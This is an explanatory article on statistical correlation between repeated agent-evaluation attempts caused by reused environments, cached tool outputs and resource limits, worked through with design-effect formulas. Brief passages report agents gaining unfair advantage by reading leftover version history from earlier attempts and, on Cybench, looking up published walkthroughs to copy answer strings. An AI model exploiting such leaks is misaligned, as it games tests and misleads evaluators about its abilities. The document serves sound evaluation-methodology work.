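# Reused environments and deterministic tool outputs in agent evaluation: why repeated attempts are correlated and how to vary the conditions

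## What an evaluation harness keeps fixed between attempts

An agent evaluation tests an AI system on a task that takes many steps and requires tools such as a command line or a web browser. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give debugging software and finding security vulnerabilities as typical problems. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same system may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators who want a dependable success rate therefore run it several times. They usually start every run from the same stored state, with the same files, installed software and saved web pages. This makes the runs comparable, but any oddity in the stored state is also present in every run, so the evaluator may learn much less from thirty runs than they would expect.

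### The parts of an evaluation

The *task* is a problem with a stated goal and a criterion of success. The *agent* is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools and act in several steps. A score measures the model and this program together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that can affect the result: files, installed software, web pages, tools, limits on memory and time, and simulated users. The agent acts on the environment by writing a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file, and the text that comes back is the *tool output*. A *scorer*, usually code, decides whether the agent succeeded. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, returns the tool outputs and applies the scorer. An *attempt* is one complete run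 of the agent on a task, from a fresh start to a score. It is also called a trial, episode, rollout or sample.

Many of these tasks come in a container, an isolated compartment on a computer with its own files and programs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of 89 hand-made command-line tasks. Each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

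In an invented example, an agent must repair a company's data pipeline inside a container without internet access. The pipeline, a chain of programs that turns raw sales files into a summary table, has begun to fail. The agent can install programming libraries from an offline package mirror, a local copy of a software repository, but only in the versions the mirror holds. A single cached page of documentation explains the library the pipeline depends on, but it describes an older version than the one in the mirror, and the instruction does not mention this. The library's source code is also in the container, so the agent can make the repair without the page. A simulated ticket system holds a colleague's report of the fault and answers each query by a fixed rule. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) includes a similar task, the repair of a robotics pipeline in a container that holds all the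 code, data and tools the agent needs.

### One attempt, and the reset after it

An attempt begins with a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the environment's state. For containers, the snapshot is a file called an image. In *OptiMAS* (2026), the software fetches the task's image, which has the exact versions of the code and its dependencies, and starts a new container from it. The harness may then add to the container. Inspect, a harness published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), copies in the files listed for the task and runs a setup script (UK AISI, *Sandboxing*).

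Next the harness sends the instruction and a description of the tools to the model, which runs elsewhere. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an arrangement in which the harness runs outside the container and passes in the commands that the model issues. In the pipeline task, the agent's first command might run the pipeline. The harness executes the command and adds the error message to the history that the model reads before its next action. The agent then opens the documentation page, edits a file, runs the pipeline again, and may continue for hundreds of turns.

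In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an attempt ends when the agent says it is finished, replies without a tool call, produces too many malformed replies, or runs out of turns, text or time. The scorer treats the final state the same way in every case. The limits also stay fixed between attempts. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) allows 300 turns and 16,384 generated tokens (word fragments) per attempt, stops ordinary commands after 120 seconds, and cuts the middle out of any tool output longer than 4,096 tokens. An agent that needs a line from the middle of a long log will miss it on every attempt unless it searches the log in pieces.

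Scoring is based on what the agent did to the environment, regardless of what it claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database. *RRSI* (2026) explains that Terminal-Bench runs tests after the agent stops and keeps them hidden from it. For the pipeline, the scorer could run the repaired programs on a sales file the agent never saw and compare the resulting table with the correct one.

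After each attempt, the harness destroys the container, starts another from the same snapshot and clears the agent's history. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) requires wiping and refilling the environment for every attempt, and Kang and colleagues also ensure that no attempt receives a solution or score from an earlier one. They invalidate an attempt and allow a replacement when the infrastructure breaks down, but they record an agent's mistake, refusal or exhausted budget as a failure.

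Resets between attempts sometimes fail. Anthropic found that its Claude model gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a UK AISI report on a cyber test in which an agent left instructions and files that later attempts found and used. Casheekar and Tangirala also ran a small demonstration with a fixed script of tool calls in place of a model. A first run asked a service to write a value, which the service did after a delay of up to a quarter of a second, and a second run began without waiting for the write. When the two runs shared a service, the late write changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero. It changed none when each run had separate storage, or when the reset waited for the write and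 then checked the restored value. Because the experimenters chose the delays, the result shows that this interference can happen, but not how common it is.

The same paper reviews the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight stated explicitly what they reset or deliberately kept between runs, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting runs as separate observations. One reviewer coded the documentation, and the ten benchmarks were chosen deliberately, so these counts are at most weak evidence about the field.

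Casheekar and Tangirala say a reset should ensure that no attempt changes the conditions of another. They add that this does not remove every source of correlation between runs. In the pipeline task, a perfect reset undoes everything the last agent did, but it also restores the outdated page, so every attempt starts with the same outdated information.

### What evaluators reuse, and why

An evaluation harness commonly keeps four kinds of things fixed between attempts. The container snapshot fixes the operating system and the installed programs and their versions. The file system supplies the task's material, such as code to repair or data to process, either as a fresh copy for each attempt or as a shared read-only folder. Cached web pages and stored tool responses replace live sources with a recording from one date. A deterministic simulator stands in for a live service and computes each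 response from the call and its own current state, so the same call in the same state returns the same result. Any tool response with this property is a *deterministic tool output*. The simulated databases of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, work this way, but a language model plays the customer, so the customer's messages vary.

The most obvious reason for reusing environments is that they take work to build and resources to run. Someone has to write each one and check that its task is solvable, and running containers takes so much memory and processing power that Inspect limits by default how many run at once. Inspect users can also skip building images when ready-made ones are on the machine. Some experiments are practical only because they reuse stored states. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) saved the container at intervals during an agent's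 run and started eight continuations from each saved point, keeping the recorded conversation intact and changing only the random seed for the model's sampling.

Reproducibility is also a reason to keep the environment fixed. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) compares a good evaluation environment to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that tests of two wings differ only in the wings' shape. Its example of what can go wrong is BrowseComp, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the live web. The team that saved a fixed collection of pages for a successor, BrowseComp-Plus, found that many of the original answers had changed or become unreachable. Two tests of the same model could therefore give different scores just because they were run in different months. UK AISI warns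 that containers can change too, because the name of a standard image may point to a newer version after an update. An evaluator who wants the old version must record its exact fingerprint.

Harnesses also restrict network access for safety. An agent under test can run arbitrary commands, and UK AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern, so the containers that Inspect configures automatically have no network access. This restriction also makes scoring fairer. CAISI reviewed transcripts of agents on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past hacking competitions, and found agents using their tools to look up published walkthroughs, sometimes copying the secret string that counts as the answer. Blocking web access prevents this, but it also means that the agent in the pipeline task has only one page of documentation and can't look for a better one.

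### Three sources of variation

Success rates vary for several reasons that are easily confused. One is the model's sampling, the random choice among possible next words, which can make two attempts diverge even from an identical start. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agent configurations ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The share of tasks solved in a single pass was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst, depending on the configuration. Some of that difference may come from variation in tool timing rather than sampling.

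The second source of variation is the environment. Besides small disturbances within one environment, the environment the evaluator built differs from others that could have served for the same task, such as one that uses a mirror with other versions or a page saved a year later. The third source is the choice of task, because an agent may solve one problem nine times in ten and the next one almost never.

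Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the contribution of the tasks from that of repeated attempts. Let *p* be the agent's probability of success on one task, and let τ² be the variance of *p* across the range of tasks from which the evaluator draws. For *M* tasks with *N* attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

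τ²/*M* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*M* × *N*).

If a benchmark has 50 tasks, an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between tasks, the standard error of the average is about 7.1 points with one attempt per task. Thirty attempts per task reduce it to 4.4, but no number of attempts can reduce it below 4.2, because more attempts average out only the variation within each task. Reducing the error that comes from differences between tasks requires more tasks.

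The formula has no term for the environment. Milletarì and Kundu hold the environment's set-up fixed, as most evaluators do, and count any randomness inside it as part of the randomness of the attempts. For a single task in a single environment, the effect of a stale page or a missing package is therefore part of *p*. More attempts give a more precise estimate of that *p*, but they don't show what *p* would have been with a different page.

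### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators summarize repeated attempts with a few standard metrics. *pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k equals *p*^*k*. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. It succeeds at least once in three attempts more than 98% of the time. A programmer who can discard bad suggestions cares about pass@k, while a company whose agent talks to customers cares about pass^k.

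In practice *p* is unknown, and evaluators estimate these quantities from *n* attempts of which *c* succeeded. They ask what would happen on average if they picked *k* of the *n* attempts at random. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For instance, if an agent succeeds in four of ten attempts, 15 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain no success and 6 contain two, so pass@2 is 67% and pass^2 is 13%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

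One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, five independent attempts would have produced a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a second attempt at those tasks usually had the same result as the first.

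If the agent attempts the pipeline task thirty times, each time from the same snapshot after a flawless reset, and fails every time, the estimates of pass@k and pass^k are zero for every *k* from 1 to 30. These estimates would be the same whether the agent could not repair this sort of pipeline under any conditions or could repair most of them but had followed the outdated page on all thirty attempts.

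## When repeated attempts count as independent and when they are correlated

When each of thirty attempts at the pipeline task starts from a clean copy of the snapshot, no attempt can influence another, so the attempts are independent in the everyday sense. Anthropic tells evaluators to start every attempt from a clean environment, but warns in the same passage that attempts which fail because of one shared limitation, such as too little memory, "are not independent". Milletarì and Kundu assume that attempts at a given task are independent, then derive a positive covariance between them, meaning that the attempts' results tend to agree.

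Repeated attempts can be independent for one observer and correlated for another, because independence depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the evaluator could have built the environment for the pipeline task in many ways, and 40% of them leave the offline mirror without a package that every possible repair needs. The agent always fails in those environments and succeeds with probability 0.3 in the others. An observer who knows the package is there expects a 30% chance of success on every attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. If the observer knows only how often the package is missing, the expected chance of success on the first attempt is 18% (0.6 × 0.3). If that attempt succeeds, the package must be there, so the expected chance for the second rises to 30%. If it fails, the probability that the package is missing rises from 40% to about 49%, and the expected chance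 for the second attempt falls to about 15%.

The observer learns from the first attempt about a cause that affects both attempts, even though the first attempt did not change the container that the second one used. Attempts from a clean snapshot are therefore *conditionally independent*, meaning independent given the environment. They are correlated when the evaluator has tried only one environment but is drawing a conclusion about a whole range of them.

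### Two things a success rate can estimate

The evaluator can use the same thirty results to estimate *p*_E, the agent's probability of success in the environment *E* that the evaluator built. The evaluator can also use them to estimate *p*, the average of *p*_E over the *population of environments*, meaning the range of environments the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. In the invented example, *p*_E is either 0 or 0.3, depending on the environment, and *p* is 0.18.

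Milletarì and Kundu make this distinction for tasks. More independent attempts can make the uncertainty as small as the evaluator likes if the goal is to estimate the agent's average success rate on a fixed benchmark. If the goal is the average over a wider population of tasks, some uncertainty would remain even if the evaluator knew the agent's exact success probability on every benchmark task, because the agent has not tried the other tasks. The same argument applies to a single task and the many environments that could have been used for it.

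Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for the population average is 7.3 points, nearly three times as large.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same answers can then support the claim that one model did better on these questions,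 but not that it is better at questions of this kind. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two measures according to their goals and asks only that they state their choice.

### From a shared environment to a correlation

The size of the correlation follows from a short calculation. Let an attempt count as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Imagine that the evaluator draws an environment at random from the population and then runs the agent in it. Taken over both steps, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so its outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits this into two parts:

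*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*p*_E) + average of *p*_E(1 − *p*_E).

The between-environment variance, Var(*p*_E), measures how much the agent's chances differ from one environment to another. The within-environment variance, the average of *p*_E(1 − *p*_E), comes from the randomness in each attempt. Multiplying out confirms the equation, since the within-environment variance equals *p* minus the average of *p*_E², the between-environment variance equals the average of *p*_E² minus *p*², and their sum is *p* − *p*².

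The average success rate determines the total variance of pass/fail results, but not how much of it comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between repeated attempts at the same question. In a NIST example that uses questions rather than environments, a group of language models scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. Results on a single table question were more consistent than results on a single argument, but they differed more from one table question to another than from one argument to another. Repeating a question therefore adds less information for the tables than for the arguments.

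The next step is to compare two attempts in the same environment. Given the environment, they are independent, so both succeed with probability *p*_E². Over the whole population, both succeed with a probability equal to the average of *p*_E². Two attempts in separately drawn environments would both succeed with probability *p*². The difference between these figures is the covariance of two attempts that share an environment, and it is exactly Var(*p*_E). Dividing it by the variance of a single outcome gives the *intraclass correlation*:

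ρ = Var(*p*_E) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

So ρ is both the correlation between two attempts in the same environment and the share of the total variance that comes from differences between environments. When outcomes are either 1 or 0, ρ also equals the chance of success after one observed success minus the chance of success after one observed failure. In the pipeline example, that is 0.300 − 0.154, or about 0.146.

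Now suppose the evaluator draws *K* environments and runs *m* attempts in each. Averaging over environments reduces the between-environment variance, and averaging over all *Km* attempts reduces the within-environment variance, so the variance of the overall success rate is

Var(*p*_E)/*K* + (average of *p*_E(1 − *p*_E))/(*Km*).

This is Milletarì and Kundu's formula with environments in place of tasks. By the definition of ρ, the between-environment variance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*) and the within-environment variance is (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*). Substituting both gives

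[*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Km*)] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The fraction *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Km*) is the variance that *Km* independent attempts would have. The correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Survey researchers have long called this multiplier the *design effect*. They often sample people in groups, for instance by choosing hospitals and then patients within each one, and patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*, a study of births in 20 hospitals, follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in defining the design effect as the actual variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the formula 1 + ρ(*m* − 1) to calculate how many extra students a study needs when it assigns whole seminar groups, rather than individuals,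 to a teaching method.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would estimate *p* equally well:

effective sample size = *Km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Attempts are independent here if each has its own freshly drawn environment. With *K* environments and *m* attempts in each, the effective sample size approaches *K*/ρ as *m* grows but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same environment. For a single environment, the limit is 1/ρ. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches the same limit for a different problem, finding which step caused a long chain of reasoning to fail. Running many continuations from one starting point helps, but correlation between their outcomes caps their effective number at 1/ρ.

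### The pipeline task in numbers

In the pipeline example, the average of *p*_E² is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. Subtracting *p*² = 0.0324 leaves a between-environment variance of 0.0216. The variance of a single outcome is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, and dividing the between-environment variance by it again gives about 0.146. With thirty attempts in one environment, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.146, or about 5.24, and the effective sample size is 30/5.24, or about 5.7. The standard error of the success rate as an estimate of *p* is 16 percentage points, compared with 7 if the thirty attempts were independent.

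Further attempts in the same environment would hardly help, because they can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.146, or about 6.8, independent attempts. To match thirty independent attempts, the evaluator would need at least five environments, with 42 attempts in each if there were only five. The table shows how quickly attempts in one environment become less informative as ρ rises.

| ρ | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | Ceiling |
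|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 300 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 75.2 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.146 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in practice, costs more than half of thirty attempts.

An effective sample size describes only the spread of the estimate. In the example, thirty attempts in one environment give a success rate of exactly zero in 40% of cases and usually near 30% in the rest. Five or six independent attempts would give a similar spread but a quite different pattern. The evaluator therefore cannot find the probability that all thirty attempts fail by putting the effective sample size of 5.7 into a formula for independent attempts, and must calculate it separately.

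The same calculation can be applied to tasks using published results. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran four models eight times on each of 25 simulated banking assignments. It estimated uncertainty by resampling the tasks 20,000 times, keeping each task's eight attempts together. The top-scoring model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 110 of 200 attempts, or 55%, with a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given an interval from about 48% to 62%. The squared ratio of the widths gives a design effect of about 4.9, so the 200 attempts carried about as much information as 41 independent ones. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* converts a design effect to a correlation by subtracting one and dividing by the group size minus one, which here gives about 0.56. This figure is rough because it rests on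 25 tasks. It also describes differences between tasks, so it doesn't estimate ρ for several environments built for the same task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, again calculated across questions. It treats a high value as good because an agent's results on the same question agree, which is sensible for someone who wants a consistent agent. But for someone estimating an average over a population of questions, a high value means that repeated attempts add little information. One of the paper's formulas for the variance of the average includes the between-question part, but the standard error it recommends for confidence intervals divides by the total number of attempts as if all were independent. On the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, a version of GPT-4o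 run 64 times per question had 6.6% accuracy and a correlation of 0.304. The recommended formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. Generalizing beyond the 26 questions requires including the design effect, which raises the standard error to about 2.7 points.

### Cases that test the definition

Environments can differ visibly without producing any correlation. Suppose a program changes the customer names and invoice dates in the sales files, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.3 regardless. Then Var(*p*_E) is zero, ρ is zero, and thirty attempts in one environment count as thirty independent attempts. The agent may even take a different route in each environment, as long as its chance of success stays the same. At the opposite extreme, the environment completely determines the result, so *p*_E is always 0 or 1. Then ρ is 1, and thirty attempts in one environment count as only one.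 *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the medical equivalent, in which a researcher would gain nothing by measuring more than one patient in a practice if all of them were identical.

Because *p*_E is a particular agent's chance of success in environment E, ρ depends on the agent as well as on the environments. An agent that ignores the documentation page and reads the library's source code may do equally well with an old page and a new one. Another agent that trusts the page may succeed with the new one and fail with the old one. The same environments would then give a ρ near zero for the first agent and a high ρ for the second. If an agent is certain to fail in every environment, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so ρ is undefined.

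An evaluator may also care about only one environment. A company that wants an agent to maintain one pipeline, in exactly the container it tested, needs *p*_E rather than *p*. All thirty attempts then count as independent. If *p*_E is 0.3, the standard error is about 8.4 points, and more attempts can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The simple formulas for pass@k and pass^k also apply, provided that the resets work. *p*_E is enough only while the company's system stays as it was during the test. Once the mirror receives new versions or someone replaces the documentation page, the company needs to know how the agent performs across a range of environments, even though it owns only one pipeline.

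An evaluator needs attempts in more than one environment to estimate ρ, because ρ depends on the between-environment variance in success rates. Suppose the agent succeeds in nine of thirty attempts in a single environment. That result is consistent with a population in which every environment gives a 30% chance of success, where ρ is zero. It is also consistent with the example in which 40% of environments are hopeless, where ρ is 0.146. Three thousand attempts in the same container would not distinguish these possibilities. Close agreement between attempts would not distinguish them either, because a low *p*_E in one environment looks the same whether or not the agent would do better elsewhere.

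The evaluator can try assumed values of the correlation, ρ. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a study outside AI research, could not estimate ρ because its data no longer recorded which of 12 groups each of 536 participants belonged to. For correlations between 0.01 and 0.10, the study calculated effective sample sizes between about 373 and 100, and it warned that such a range does not replace an estimate. For thirty attempts in one environment, the same correlations give effective sample sizes from about 23 down to 8. These calculations are mainly useful for checking whether a conclusion still holds at a moderate ρ. Values from classrooms or clinics give no reason to think that agent environments fall in the same range.

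Attempts that alter a shared live system are harder to handle. The derivation assumed that attempts are independent once the environment is given, and leftover changes, such as the notes and version histories that agents have found from earlier attempts, break that assumption. This interference adds a covariance within each environment. The covariance is positive if a successful agent leaves its solution behind, because later agents are then more likely to succeed. It is negative if each agent must book a seat on a real flight with one seat left, because a success guarantees that the next attempt fails. The probability of success also depends on the order of the attempts, so it is no longer the same for all of them. The formula for the effective sample size therefore does not apply, and even an evaluator who cares about only one environment cannot count thirty attempts as thirty independent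 ones. Milletarì and Kundu leave this kind of dependence to future work.

Anthropic's warning covers both kinds of dependence, since it includes leftover files and memory shortages. The two kinds need different remedies. A better reset removes leftover files, but it doesn't change a memory limit that is part of the environment's definition. Memory can also run short because many containers share one machine. In that case the attempts do affect each other, and running fewer at a time would help.

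### Whether there is a population of environments

The calculation assumes a population of environments, and one can reasonably doubt that this population is well defined. There is no list of the containers that could have been used for the pipeline task. An engineer built the one the evaluator used, so it was not drawn at random. If the choice of population is arbitrary, the values of *p* and ρ are arbitrary too.

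Both *p* and ρ depend on which environments the evaluator includes in the population. If the evaluator regards a mirror without the necessary package as a mistake in the test and would discard that environment, the population contains only sound environments, so *p* is 0.3 and ρ is zero. If mirrors at real companies often lack packages and the evaluator wants to know how the agent would perform there, the flawed environments belong in the population, so *p* is 0.18 and ρ is 0.146. Either choice is valid. But with the narrower population, if the engineer left out the package by accident and nobody noticed, the thirty failures come from an environment outside the population. They bias the estimate, and adjusting the effective sample size does not correct that bias.

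The claim that an agent cannot repair pipelines of this kind covers environments that nobody has tested, so it carries uncertainty about them even if the evaluator never names a population. Only a claim about the one container avoids this uncertainty. The evaluator can define the population by listing the details that should not matter to the conclusion, such as the versions in the mirror, the age of the documentation page and the wording of the colleague's report, along with the range over which each may vary. These choices will be debatable, and listing them lets readers challenge them.

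*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to agent leaderboards. This method from educational and psychological measurement requires the analyst to state the range of conditions over which a result should hold. The paper argues that reliability belongs to a particular object of measurement, range of conditions and data-collection design, rather than to a benchmark itself. It uses almost 31,000 attempts on 22 benchmarks to estimate how dependable the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ran from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of a model and the program around it, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from any particular program. Both analyses used the same attempt results and differed only in the conclusion they were meant to support. If an evaluator doesn't state the range of conditions, readers can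 mistake the higher estimates for the reliability of model rankings across programs.

The tested environments may not represent the stated population. Milletarì and Kundu call independent random draws a modeling assumption and warn that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model. The same applies to environments. If an engineer tests each container before use, the sample probably has a smaller share of broken containers than the population, and running more attempts won't correct that difference.

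Environments from one source may also share features that the wider population lacks, which makes *K* smaller than it looks. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit on leaderboards, where evaluators had run most models with only a few different programs. Because there were so few programs, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. If an engineer builds ten pipeline environments from one base image and all ten contain the same outdated page, they count as one environment when measuring that page's effect.

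## How reused state and fixed tool outputs carry one cause into every attempt

In the pipeline task, the snapshot puts the outdated page in every container, but the page can spoil thirty attempts only if the agent tends to open it and act on it. The agent does open it in most attempts, and the old instructions then break the repair in the same way each time. A shared detail can also cause repeated successes that the agent would seldom achieve in other environments. Container snapshots, file systems, cached responses and deterministic simulators can each cause both repeated failures and repeated successes.

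### Container snapshots

Every copy of a container image holds the same program versions. A language model's knowledge of a library comes largely from text about the versions that were common when its developers collected the training data. If the offline mirror in the pipeline task holds a newer version with a renamed function, the agent will tend to write the old name on every attempt and get the same error. It can recover by reading the source code, but this uses turns and time.

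A version mismatch can also help the agent. Suppose the engineer who built the image forgot to delete an old copy of the library, the version that the outdated page describes. An agent that follows the page then writes code that runs, and it succeeds on all thirty attempts. In a container without the forgotten copy, the same code would fail.

Missing tools and network rules block particular routes to a solution. Without a compiler, the agent cannot install a package that the mirror supplies only as uncompiled source code. Another package may need to download data files when it first runs, and every attempt that chooses it gets stuck there because the container has no internet access. A blocked route does more damage the more often the agent chooses it.

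Resetting a container to its snapshot restores the files but not the date, because a container normally takes the time from the machine it runs on. If the package mirror's security certificate expires in June, the agent can install packages on every attempt in May but on none in July. An evaluator who tests one model in May and another in July could mistake the effect of the expired certificate for a difference between the models.

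Memory limits can also decide the result, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on them. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the current version of the command-line benchmark, did not match the public leaderboard, and errors in the container infrastructure caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system used the recommended memory as both the amount guaranteed to a container and the limit at which it killed the container, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommendation briefly.

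Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between strict enforcement and three times the resources, the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Between three times the resources and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. From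 strict enforcement to no limit, the success rate rose by 6 points in total.

The benchmark's bn-fit-modify task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A model that always starts by installing the large packages will therefore fail attempt after attempt under the tight limit, even if it is able to fit the network. With generous memory, the same approach succeeds, and the evaluator can't tell from the score that the solution depends on a large machine.

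An average over a benchmark can hide how much a limit matters for one task. A rise of 6 points across Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is equivalent to about five tasks going from certain failure to certain success. Anthropic names two tasks whose success rates rose significantly with more memory, so the gain was not spread evenly. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic attributes the smaller gain to the lighter demands of those problems. The effect had the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

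Only some of the failures at a tight memory limit come from a cause that every attempt shares. A brief spike in memory use may kill one container but not the next, which adds variation between attempts in the same environment. An installation that always needs more memory than the container has will fail every time. The same limit can therefore cause both random and consistent failures, depending on the task and on what the agent tries to do.

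### Fixed file systems

An agent usually starts by listing the files and opening a few of them. Since every attempt begins with the same list, an agent that opens a file because of its name in one attempt will probably open it again in the next. What the agent reads first also influences the rest of the attempt, because it stays in the history. Two attempts may use different commands after the first few minutes and still work from the same wrong diagnosis.

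Suppose the folder for the pipeline task contains a note in which a colleague wrongly blames the fault on the sales files. The agent opens the note first on 90% of attempts if it is called README_FIRST, but on only 20% if it is called old_notes. Attempts that start with the note succeed 5% of the time, because the agent uses most of its turns cleaning data that was never faulty. Attempts that start with the code succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore 10.5% with the first name and 49% with the second, although the note's text and the necessary repair are the same. If the two names are equally common in the population of environments, ρ, the correlation between attempts in the same environment, is about 0.18, and thirty attempts in one environment give about as much information as five independent ones.

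In this example, the agent's behavior can still vary between attempts. One attempt in ten avoids the misleading note even when it is called README_FIRST, and some of those attempts succeed. An evaluator reading the results would see a mix of approaches and outcomes, and might not notice that the file name had lowered every attempt's chance of success.

Standard listing commands sort names alphabetically, so an agent that reads only the start of a long list will see a folder called archive and may never reach one called transform. If the harness shortens long outputs, it will hide the same files in every attempt from the same snapshot. Renaming a folder would change which files are hidden.

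Files can also give the solution away. Suppose the engineer created the fault by editing a working program, and the text editor saved a backup of the original in the same folder. An agent that compares the two files finds the fault within a minute. Thirty successes would then show that the agent can spot the difference between two files, which is much easier than diagnosing a broken pipeline from its error messages. A clue the engineer planted on purpose can have the same effect if it is always in the first folder the agent opens. The agent may fail to find a similar clue in a less obvious place, and repeated attempts would never reveal this.

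### Cached pages and recorded tool responses

Evaluators began to record tool responses because live services kept changing. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined ToolBench, an older benchmark in which agents call many online services through their APIs. Only 44.4% of the calls they tried still worked, and the agents they retested scored lower than in the original results. When they disabled some of the working services, scores fell further.

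StableToolBench places a "virtual API server" between the agent and these services. The server first checks a cache for a call to the same service with the same arguments, and returns the recorded response if it finds one. Otherwise it tries the live service. If that fails too, the language model GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible response from the service's documentation and up to five recorded examples. The server then caches the new response, whether real or generated. With this server in place, disabling half of the working services no longer changed the scores by more than their normal variation.

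The drawback of this stability is that the first response to a call is reused in every later attempt that makes the same call. A human evaluator checked 50 of the simulated responses against the documentation and judged 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and the rest uncertain. An unreasonable response starts as a random error by the simulator, but once it is cached, every later agent that makes the call receives it. The benchmark also keeps some APIs that return errors, for realism, so a fault from the day of the recording can persist long after the real service has recovered.

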